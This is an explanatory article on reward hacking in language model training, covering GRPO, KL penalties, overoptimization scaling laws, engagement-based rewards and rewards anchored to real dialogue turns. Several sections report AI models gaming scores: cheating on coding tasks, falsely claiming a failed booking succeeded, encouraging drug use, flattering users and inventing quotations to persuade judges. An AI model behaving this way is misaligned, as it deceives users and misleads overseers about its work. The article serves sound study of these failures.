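# Reward hacking in language model training, and rewards tied to text the model did not write

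## What a training reward is, and what it means to game one

Reward hacking means raising a training score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. The problem is older than language models. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a program in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course, and universities that rejected their best applicants to look selective. The problem is harder to see in language models because much of what people want from text, such as a coherent conversation, has no exact measure, so developers train models to raise a computable score instead. One response is to tie the score to text the model did not write, such as the reply a real person gave at the same point in a conversation. The effect of this change depends on how a language model learns and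 what a reward does to it.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives 0.5 to "I", then 0.2 to "hope", then 0.4 to "so", the probability of the reply "I hope so" is 0.04. Such products shrink towards zero as texts get longer, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −3.22. This sum is the reply's log-probability, which is never above zero and is closer to zero when the model gives the reply a higher probability. A model that gave the same three tokens 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 would give the reply a log-probability of −2.30.

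Most of a model's training raises the log-probability of the token that comes next in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of chosen examples, such as dialogues or worked answers. In both cases, the model learns from text that already exists.

Reinforcement learning starts from text that the model produces during training. Researchers then call the model the policy, because they treat it as something that chooses outputs and collects a number, the reward, for each. A reward that stands in for a quality nobody can compute directly is a proxy reward. A widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs (64 per question in that paper). Some rule or model scores them, and the algorithm compares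 each score with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and $A_i$ is the "advantage" of the output. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the two better-scoring replies more probable and the other two less so, and a cap keeps each step small. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second network about the size of the policy. Using the group average instead removes the need for that network, which saves a lot of memory.

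The advantage measures only how a reply compares with the other replies to the same prompt, a point that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also stresses. All four replies in the example could be bad, and training would still reinforce the one that scored 0.8. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a score, so training reinforces a reply that happened to contain a phrase the judge favours as strongly as one that made more sense than the others, if both get the same score.

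Many policies write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. The simplest version of GRPO gives one reward at the end of the output and assigns every token the same advantage. Training therefore makes the reasoning more or less probable along with the answer, even when the reward depends only on the answer.

Reinforcement learning can carry a policy a long way from ordinary language, and most set-ups charge for the distance. The charge takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed earlier model, usually the one that came out of SFT. In its older form it subtracts from the reward, at each token,

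$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{earlier}}(\text{token})}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{earlier}}$ are the probabilities under the two models and $\beta$ sets the price. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a token that has become ten times as probable as it used to be costs about 0.09. GRPO puts the divergence directly into the training objective and leaves the reward alone, but the purpose is the same. The penalty makes every departure costly, the good ones included. (Papers often call the earlier model the "reference model". It has nothing to do with reference text, which is text from a source other than the policy, against which a reward can score the policy.)

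### When the score and the quality part company

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for what it would earn under a perfect measure of the designers' goal. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

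In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the real thing.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot earns a point for the attic alone, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although two clean rooms are better than one. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy still ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. An incomplete score can therefore be safe, but it doesn't take much to make a score unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the robot earns one point for each, the proxy still never ranks a worse result higher. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns two points for a real worth of 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone earns one point for a real worth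 of 3.

Over the set of all policies that may act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. A language model samples its words from its own probabilities, so it is such a policy, and one should expect any informative but imperfect score for conversational quality to be hackable in this sense. The theorem establishes only that some change in policy would raise the score while lowering the quality. It does not establish whether a given training run will make that change, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative.

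In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model would typically be the SFT model. Hacking has occurred when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition excludes scores that were never related to the goal and results that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy's. The framework also helps to explain the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty for distance from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. Their theory supports using a measure of distance other than KL, one that also covers the situations a policy's actions lead to.

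For someone choosing a reward, it is too lenient to count reward hacking only when the intended quality falls. If a chatbot's coherence score climbs for a thousand steps while its conversations get no better, the score has already failed. A more useful definition of reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stays the same or gets worse. Both often rise at first. Reward hacking requires no malfunction or intent, only that the training algorithm finds outputs that the reward, as written, rates highly.

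Reward hacking differs from both overfitting and lack of skill. An overfitted policy does well on its training prompts and worse on new ones, so scoring it on new prompts with the same reward is enough to expose the problem. A policy that has hacked its reward may score just as well on new prompts, because the phrases or habits that earn high scores work there too. Detecting this takes another measurement, such as having people compare replies without knowing which came from the model. When a weak model writes a muddled reply and gets a low score, the score is working as intended. Bad output alone is therefore not evidence of reward hacking, which shows up as a higher score without an improvement in quality.

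The problem persists in more capable models. In June, the evaluation organization METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, about 71 hours when they were discarded, and over 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every coding model tested searched for the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, even in an environment from which the answers could not leak.

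Gui argues that the models picked up the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but it remains an inference, because traces of finished models cannot settle it. How often models cheat also varies widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, on only 25 scenarios. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such figures, because the one term covers tampering with a test environment, exploiting a learned reward, and neglecting whatever the score leaves out. A rate for coding agents therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model will flatter a judge of conversation.

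### Tying the reward to text from elsewhere

An anchored reward is one that depends on reference text the policy did not write and cannot change. The reference text can be very short, such as the answer key to an arithmetic problem. For conversation and prose, the natural choice is a held-out continuation, which is the real next part of a document or dialogue. The training set-up hides this text from the policy while it acts and uses it only for scoring. Any existing transcript supplies many such continuations, and nobody has to grade anything.

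The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary. Among rewards that need no fresh human judgment, it separates those that depend on a stored reference from those that depend on the model's own statistics or on events in an environment, such as a program passing its tests. A reward for matching the answer that most of the policy's own samples give depends on the model's own statistics, because the policy wrote the target against which its output is compared.

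To see where an anchored reward might give way, it helps to take it apart.

The reference text may come from a person speaking in a real conversation, an expert writing a model answer, or another language model. This source limits what a model can learn from the reward. If the reference dialogues are stilted, the reward will push the model toward stilted text, however careful the rest of the design.

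A comparator then turns the policy's output and the reference text into a number. It may check for an exact match, which rejects every paraphrase. It may use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade how well the two texts agree, in which case the judge's own preferences affect the reward. Or it may compute the probability of the reference text given what the policy wrote. An anchored reward is still easy to game if the comparator readily gives high scores to outputs that don't deserve them.

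Probabilities come from a model called the scorer, which can be the policy itself or a separate model with fixed parameters. When the policy is its own scorer, training changes the scorer along with what it scores. A fixed scorer's errors stay the same throughout training, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

### One conversation, scored twice

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) has an example that shows the difference anchoring makes. In a conversation from a collection of everyday dialogues, one speaker says their cat has run away and they still hope she will come back. The other person's actual reply was "I hope she does. Do you think you'll ever get another pet?"

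A reward could come from an LLM judge that sees only the conversation and the policy's reply, and is instructed to rate whether the reply sounds coherent. (The judge in the actual experiment also saw the real answer.) One of the trained models in the study replied, "Do you know where she went?" A careless judge would pass this reply because it is fluent and on topic, although the speaker had already answered the question. A longer reply that expressed sympathy, restated the loss and offered to help search might score even higher, whether or not anybody talks like that. This judge's scores are not anchored to the real answer, since deleting it from the dataset would not change any of them.

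Now suppose the reward is the log-probability of the real answer. The policy writes a thought about what the other person is likely to say, and a scorer reads the conversation and the thought and computes the probability of the answer's twelve words. In an invented example, the log-probability is −30 without a thought and −26 after the thought that a friend would share the hope and then ask about the future. The gain of 4 means the real answer is about 55 times as probable. Extra sympathy in the thought raises the reward only to the extent that it makes these words more likely. A scorer also provably gets the highest average log-probability when its probabilities match how often people say each thing.

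The drawback is that this reward credits only one of many good answers, a limitation that Yang and colleagues note for reference-based rewards in general. Another model in the same study replied, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute." Gandhi and colleagues regard this reply as natural and empathetic. It would receive nothing under the log-probability reward, which does not evaluate the model's own reply. The person who did answer might also have been tired or tactless that day, in which case the reward would have favoured accurate prediction of a poor reply.

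## Why scores for coherence and conversational quality are easy to game

A coherence score depends on the conversation so far and the proposed reply. During training the conversation is fixed and the policy writes the reply, so the policy controls everything that can raise the score. This makes the score easy to game because many very different replies earn the same high score, including some that nobody would want to receive.

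Suppose someone writes that they have accepted a job in another city and haven't told their sister yet. "Congratulations! How are you feeling about it?" is a coherent reply, but it would fit news of a baby or a new house just as well. A judge looking for contradictions or irrelevance will find none. "Will she mind you leaving?" is a better reply if the two are close, but an odd one if they aren't. As illustrative scores, suppose the judge assesses every reply correctly and gives the all-purpose reply 7.5 out of 10 each time, and the specific question 9 when it suits the situation and 4 when it doesn't. If the question suits the situation 60% of the time, it averages 7, and training will replace it with the all-purpose reply.

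A judge that grades one reply at a time also cannot detect that the model ends every turn with "What do you think?". A reply that agrees with the speaker is unlikely to contradict the conversation, so it can score well even when the speaker is wrong. A long reply can mention more of what the speaker said, which makes it seem attentive unless it is so long that the reader stops reading.

### How training finds the flaws

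Take the simplest kind of imperfect score, which is the true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. Both follow a bell curve and both average zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how good one should expect a reply with score $s$ to be:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

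If the judge's errors have the same variance as the replies' true quality, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average, and the other point comes from the judge's error. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies therefore selects for errors in a reply's favor as well as for quality.

Picking among replies leaves the model as it was, whereas reinforcement learning turns the pick into a habit. The policy that maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty has the form

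$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{earlier}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is a reply, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the price of the penalty. Suppose 1% of the earlier model's replies end on a compliment, and the judge gives these replies 0.5 more than otherwise equal ones. At a price of 0.1, the odds of a compliment go up by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and compliments go from 1% of replies to 60%. Someone who checked the judge on the earlier model's replies would hardly have noticed the bias, since it affected one reply in a hundred.

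*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a reward learned from human annotations comes to favour bad text. Noise in the annotations may correlate by chance with some feature of the text. A feature may have a real correlation with quality in the data without causing it. Or the policy may start to write text unlike the reward's training data. In all three cases, the reward can do well on its own test data and still train the policy to write bad text.

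Gao and colleagues point out that errors in the score that are unrelated to quality would only slow improvement, not reverse it. Quality falls only if the score becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In their example, the longer answers in the reward model's training data may nearly always be the better ones. A policy trained on that reward then writes answers longer than any in the data, and its score keeps rising after the added text stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

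### Overoptimization curves

Tracking this process with human raters at every step would take far too many ratings, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model, a language model trained on comparisons between replies to output a score. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices and serve as proxies for it. They optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

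They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimized policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

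Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly exploitation of the proxy reduces it.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the true score has risen by 1 and the KL divergence is $d^2 = 4$ nats. Best-of-$n$ sampling produces a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing among about 147 replies. Choosing among 22,000 would reach $d = 3$ and reduce the gain to 0.75, even though the chosen replies would score higher on the proxy. At $d = 4$ the gain is zero. The reinforcement learning curve has the same shape, but it rises and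 falls over longer distances and peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Gold scores improved with more training data and larger reward models, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

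Later work has mostly extended these curves. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to these methods too, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length in the same experiments changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, so the policy could evidently still exploit other biases.

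Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over its starting point, where $K$ is the divergence the policy may use, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum gives the familiar rise with the square root of the divergence. The second is a ceiling set by the data, and it rises very slowly.

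Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two curves are hard to tell apart for that proxy. On either curve, the best gold score rises slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

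In the theorem, a policy that uses the comparisons as well as possible reaches the ceiling and stays there. The fall in the older curves must therefore come from reward models that score unfamiliar text inaccurately, and better reward models could in principle flatten it. Aouad and colleagues did not test this with human preferences, and they reweighted or selected sampled replies instead of training a policy.

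### Optimizing for engagement and approval

Developers can collect real users' reactions for free. These reactions might also seem to avoid the errors of a learned judge, since people know whether they enjoyed a conversation.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from users of BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online. They recorded how the user responded to each of the bot's messages and trained a classifier to predict this from the conversation and the bot's message alone. The bot then wrote 20 candidate replies and used the one with the best predicted response. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the unmodified bot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled the replies' traits. The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

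| What the classifier predicts | Win rate | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unmodified bot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully, in 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that keep the user talking produced no improvement that people could see, and nearly 50% more controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot was provoking users into replying again. Aiming for long answers from users produced the replies that crowdworkers liked best, but also made the bot unfriendly more often. The joy signal did well on both counts, so a crude proxy isn't always harmful. All the signals in the table led the bot to ask for information more often, which is an easy way to get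 a response.

These effects appeared with mild optimization. Choosing the best of 20 replies corresponds to a divergence of about 2 nats, well short of the peak in the worked example. Although the classifier was trained on real people's messages, its score is not an anchored reward, because when the bot chooses a reply, the classifier's only inputs are the conversation and the candidate, as they would be for a coherence judge.

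In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. They used another language model to predict whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, trained Llama on the best and worst conversations, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

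In the booking conversations, the reservation tool returned an error that the user could not see, but the trained model said the table was booked and wished the couple a happy anniversary. A satisfied user gives a thumbs-up before finding out that the booking failed. In another conversation, the model encouraged a recovering heroin user to take a small dose before an important evening.

When only 2% of users would reward such behaviour, the policy still learned to recognize them from the conversation and treated everyone else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals. When the researchers gave the models a hidden space for reasoning, the models used much of it to justify what training had rewarded. The users were simulated, and real people may be harder to please with a false booking. Williams and colleagues reply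 that the 2% result makes this less reassuring, because only a small minority of users need to give this kind of feedback.

A milder case reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first statement, which said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's later, fuller explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

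*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem, though some testers found the model slightly "off". OpenAI released the model because users responded well to it in A/B tests, which show two versions to different groups. Such a test measures much the same thing as a thumbs-up, which is how much people like a reply when they read it, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please them in the moment. This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, but it agrees with what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation.

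### Judges that lack the information they need

An LLM judge can be very lenient, though it is cheaper than a panel of people and has no feelings to flatter. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on recordings of spoken conversations, some of which contained deliberate faults such as irrelevant answers and interruptions. On a set of 40 conversations where the judge had to name the type of fault, if any, GPT-4o was right 37.5% of the time and passed most of the faulty ones as correct. It called one exchange "smooth" even though the assistant had cut the user off.

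On 53 clips of real people talking, GPT-4o's accuracy was 92%, the best of any judge tested, but its F1 score, averaged so that good and bad conversations count equally, was 0.65. The most likely explanation is that nearly all of the conversations were good, so a judge could achieve high accuracy by passing almost everything. Such a judge would be close to useless in reinforcement learning because it would seldom distinguish a faulty reply from the others in its group.

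In the BlenderBot study, Pang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two replies was better. Its judgments often differed from the experts' on individual pairs, although its averages followed roughly the same trend as the crowdworkers'. A developer can tolerate these errors when comparing two finished models, but they are harder to average out in training, which uses the score of every reply.

How far a trivial strategy can mislead a judge depends heavily on what the judge gets to read, as a dispute over one paper shows. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) presents evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on human preferences supplies the score, makes models better at convincing people without making them right more often. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question and argued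 for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. After training, its programs were harder to read, and partly wrong ones still passed the evaluators' tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the story task, which cut the stories off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model's input included the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but none of the story, so it could score only whether the argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the reward rose throughout training, but the policy ended up giving the same letter in about 98% of its answers, whatever the question, and inventing quotations to support it.

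Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. In a further run, they kept Llama 3.1 but again left out the text that had been missing in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, and they concluded that reward hacking had disappeared. Under the broader definition it had not, because the reward rose while the answers got no better. The run does show that missing text alone doesn't explain the original drop in accuracy.

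The correction covers one task with one type of reward model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human judges or retrain on the programming task, where they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead (Carroll was also a lead author of the study with simulated users), but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training leads models to mislead. For anyone designing a reward, the more useful finding is how much it helped to give both models the story, which made correct answers score higher than answers that only sounded correct.

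### Several rewards instead of one

If too many bad replies can still get a high coherence score, adding other scores should rule some of them out. Researchers on spoken dialogue have good reason to try this, because a reply can make sense and still sound robotic or come at the wrong moment.

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone conversations. Their model produced ten candidate replies for each turn, and Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, graded the text of each from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. A separate measure screened out repetitive text, which suggests that the researchers did not rely on Qwen's grades to catch it. Other scores measured how natural and intelligible the voice was, and how closely its emotion matched that of the original speaker at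 that point. The researchers used these scores to build 165,700 pairs of better and worse replies, then trained the model on them with DPO.

Training on the coherence pairs alone raised the average grade from 6.18 to 6.33 and cut the share of replies graded below 5 from 10.2% to 7.1%. Repetition also fell a good deal. Word overlap with what the real person had said went from 12.1 to 11.9, so by this crude measure the replies came no closer to human ones. Arora and colleagues also noticed that some replies had become "overly safe or generic" and did little to move the conversation on. The grades in this test came from a smaller model of the same Qwen family as the judge used in training, so part of the small gain may reflect biases the two models share.

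Training on all the pairs together kept the coherence gain and improved the voice, but it made emotion worse. Naturalness rose from 2.16 to 2.85 on an automatic scale, compared with 3.06 after training for naturalness alone, and word errors in the speech fell from 6.1% to 1.7%. The researchers scored emotion by ranking the systems on how well they matched the real speaker's emotion, with lower ranks better. This was the only one of the four scores tied to what a real person had done. The average rank was 2.29 for the untrained model, 1.98 after training on emotion alone, and 3.00 after training on everything. The researchers suspect that the coherence judge was rewarding bland replies, which leave less room for emotion.

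Using several rewards does help with qualities that a coherence score doesn't measure, such as a clear voice. But it doesn't fix the coherence score itself, and the scores can conflict. The GPT-4o update had a similar problem, when an added signal weakened a useful existing one. Arora and colleagues used only automatic measures, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the result.

Chen and colleagues combine their scores more strictly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge for full-duplex systems, which can listen and speak at the same time. The judge assesses the content and timing of a conversation separately, then gives a 1 only if both are acceptable. A policy could not make up for constant interruptions with well-phrased answers, as it could if the reward were the sum of the two scores. The judge was right about 98.5% of synthetic conversations like those in its training data,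 but only about 77% of 44 real conversations between people and machines (GPT-4o was right about 68%). The drop matters because a policy in training keeps producing conversations that are new to the judge. Chen and colleagues have not yet used their judge to train anything.

### What stronger judges, ensembles and KL penalties can do

Coherence scores are still useful, and a better judge leads to real improvement. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the constant that reduces the true score shrank steadily as the reward model grew, so the true score peaked later and at a higher value. The corrected story task shows that giving a judge the missing facts can help even more, and a judge that also sees what a real person said next can compare the model's text with it.

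Developers can also keep a reward model up to date by collecting new human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the true score under reinforcement learning. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the people comparing outputs can recognize quality. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round, but the policy still learned to manipulate because their simulated users approved of manipulative responses. Such errors could not arise in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition.

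Ensembles address a different weakness, the mistakes of individual judges. If several judges make unrelated mistakes, a reply that exploits one judge's mistakes gains no advantage with the others, and averaging the scores removes much of the error. In the earlier case where quality and error have equal variance, half of any lead in score is real. Averaging five judges with unrelated errors raises that share to 83%. But judges trained on similar data tend to share preferences, probably including one for long or agreeable replies. If the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.5, five judges raise the share only to 62.5%, and no number of judges can raise it above 67%. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experimental work as showing that ensembles can reduce overoptimization, and the title of one paper they cite states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

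In experiments with simulated users, removing training conversations that an LLM judge flagged as problematic helped somewhat, but in some cases the policy learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour very little but improved the models' results on safety tests. This is arguably worse than doing nothing, because it hides the problem.

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the judge's errors, but it doesn't correct them. In the compliment example, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 would hold compliments to 2.7% of replies instead of 60%. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early: at any given divergence, the true score was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Their result doesn't contradict Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns a suitably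 large penalty and a proxy that starts out correlated with the true reward. Stopping early helps if one knows when to stop. Aouad and colleagues' rule is to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

A policy's distance from its earlier behaviour is also a poor guide to harm. Raising the share of replies that contain compliments from 1% to 60% requires a divergence of only about 2.1 nats, roughly the same as BlenderBot's choice among 20 candidates. Most penalties also use the average divergence, which can be small even when behaviour changes greatly for a few users. A policy that diverges by 50 nats with 2% of users, and not at all with everyone else, has an average divergence of 1 nat.

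## A dialogue experiment comparing judge scores with the real next turn

Judges of conversation often lack the information they need, and one remedy is to show them what a real person said next. Gandhi and colleagues tried this in the study with the runaway cat conversation. They trained one small model in four ways. In two, the reward was a score from a judge that read the real reply, and in the other two it was the probability of that reply. People then compared the models' replies with the real ones.

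### One model trained four ways

The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 two-person dialogues that people wrote to resemble everyday talk about work, school and leisure. Gandhi and colleagues split each dialogue at every turn, which produced 76,052 training examples. Each example contained the conversation so far and the real next turn, so a dialogue of eight turns gave seven examples. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

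Two of the four versions learned from a judge's grades, one replying directly and the other writing a chain of thought first. For each conversation, the policy wrote 16 replies, and a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct compared each one with the real reply. This judge gave one grade from 0 to 1 for how closely the two agreed in meaning and intent, and another for whether the policy's reply contained all the information in the real one. GRPO then updated the policy, using the sum of the two grades as the reward.

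The remaining two versions were trained to raise the log-probability of the real reply. The version without a chain of thought was ordinary SFT. In the other, the policy wrote 16 thoughts per conversation, and each thought's reward was the log-probability the policy gave the real reply after that thought. The same update also trained the policy to imitate the real reply directly, as SFT does.

Gandhi and colleagues chose the judge's two criteria after comparing LLM judges with human annotations of 50 samples. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, had correlations with the human annotations of only 0.34 for the speaker's intentions and 0.35 for style, so they dropped both criteria. The correlations for completeness and similarity of meaning were above 0.5. Claude cost too much to use in training, so they compared Qwen's grades with Claude's on 100 samples. The correlations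 for the two remaining criteria were again above 0.5, and they trained with Qwen.

This is weak support for the judge. If people's scores correlate with Claude's at 0.5, and Claude's with Qwen's at 0.5, the correlation between people's scores and Qwen's could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The paper reports correlations with people's scores only for Claude. The sample is also small. With 50 samples, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68, which includes the rejected style criterion's correlation of 0.35.

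### What happened to the scores and the replies

Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real replies, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they picked the more natural and appropriate reply or declared a tie.

| Training | Judge score (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
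| Judge, no thinking | about 1.4 | −4.4 | none |
| Judge, with thinking | about 1.8 | −10.2 | none |
| SFT on the real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with thinking | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose steadily throughout training, while the share of comparisons the replies won fell from more than a third to zero, which is reward hacking under every definition given earlier.

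The log-probabilities are evidently averages per token, because totals for whole replies would be far lower. If so, the original model gave each token in the real next turn a typical probability of about 3%. SFT raised this to 18%, and log-probability training with thoughts raised it to 29%. Judge training with thoughts lowered it to about 1 in 27,000.

Thinking raised the judge-trained model's score but lowered its log-probability, whereas it raised the log-probability of the model trained on log-probability. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought amplifies whatever objective a model is trained on. These results fit that conclusion, but they come from one small model on one dataset.

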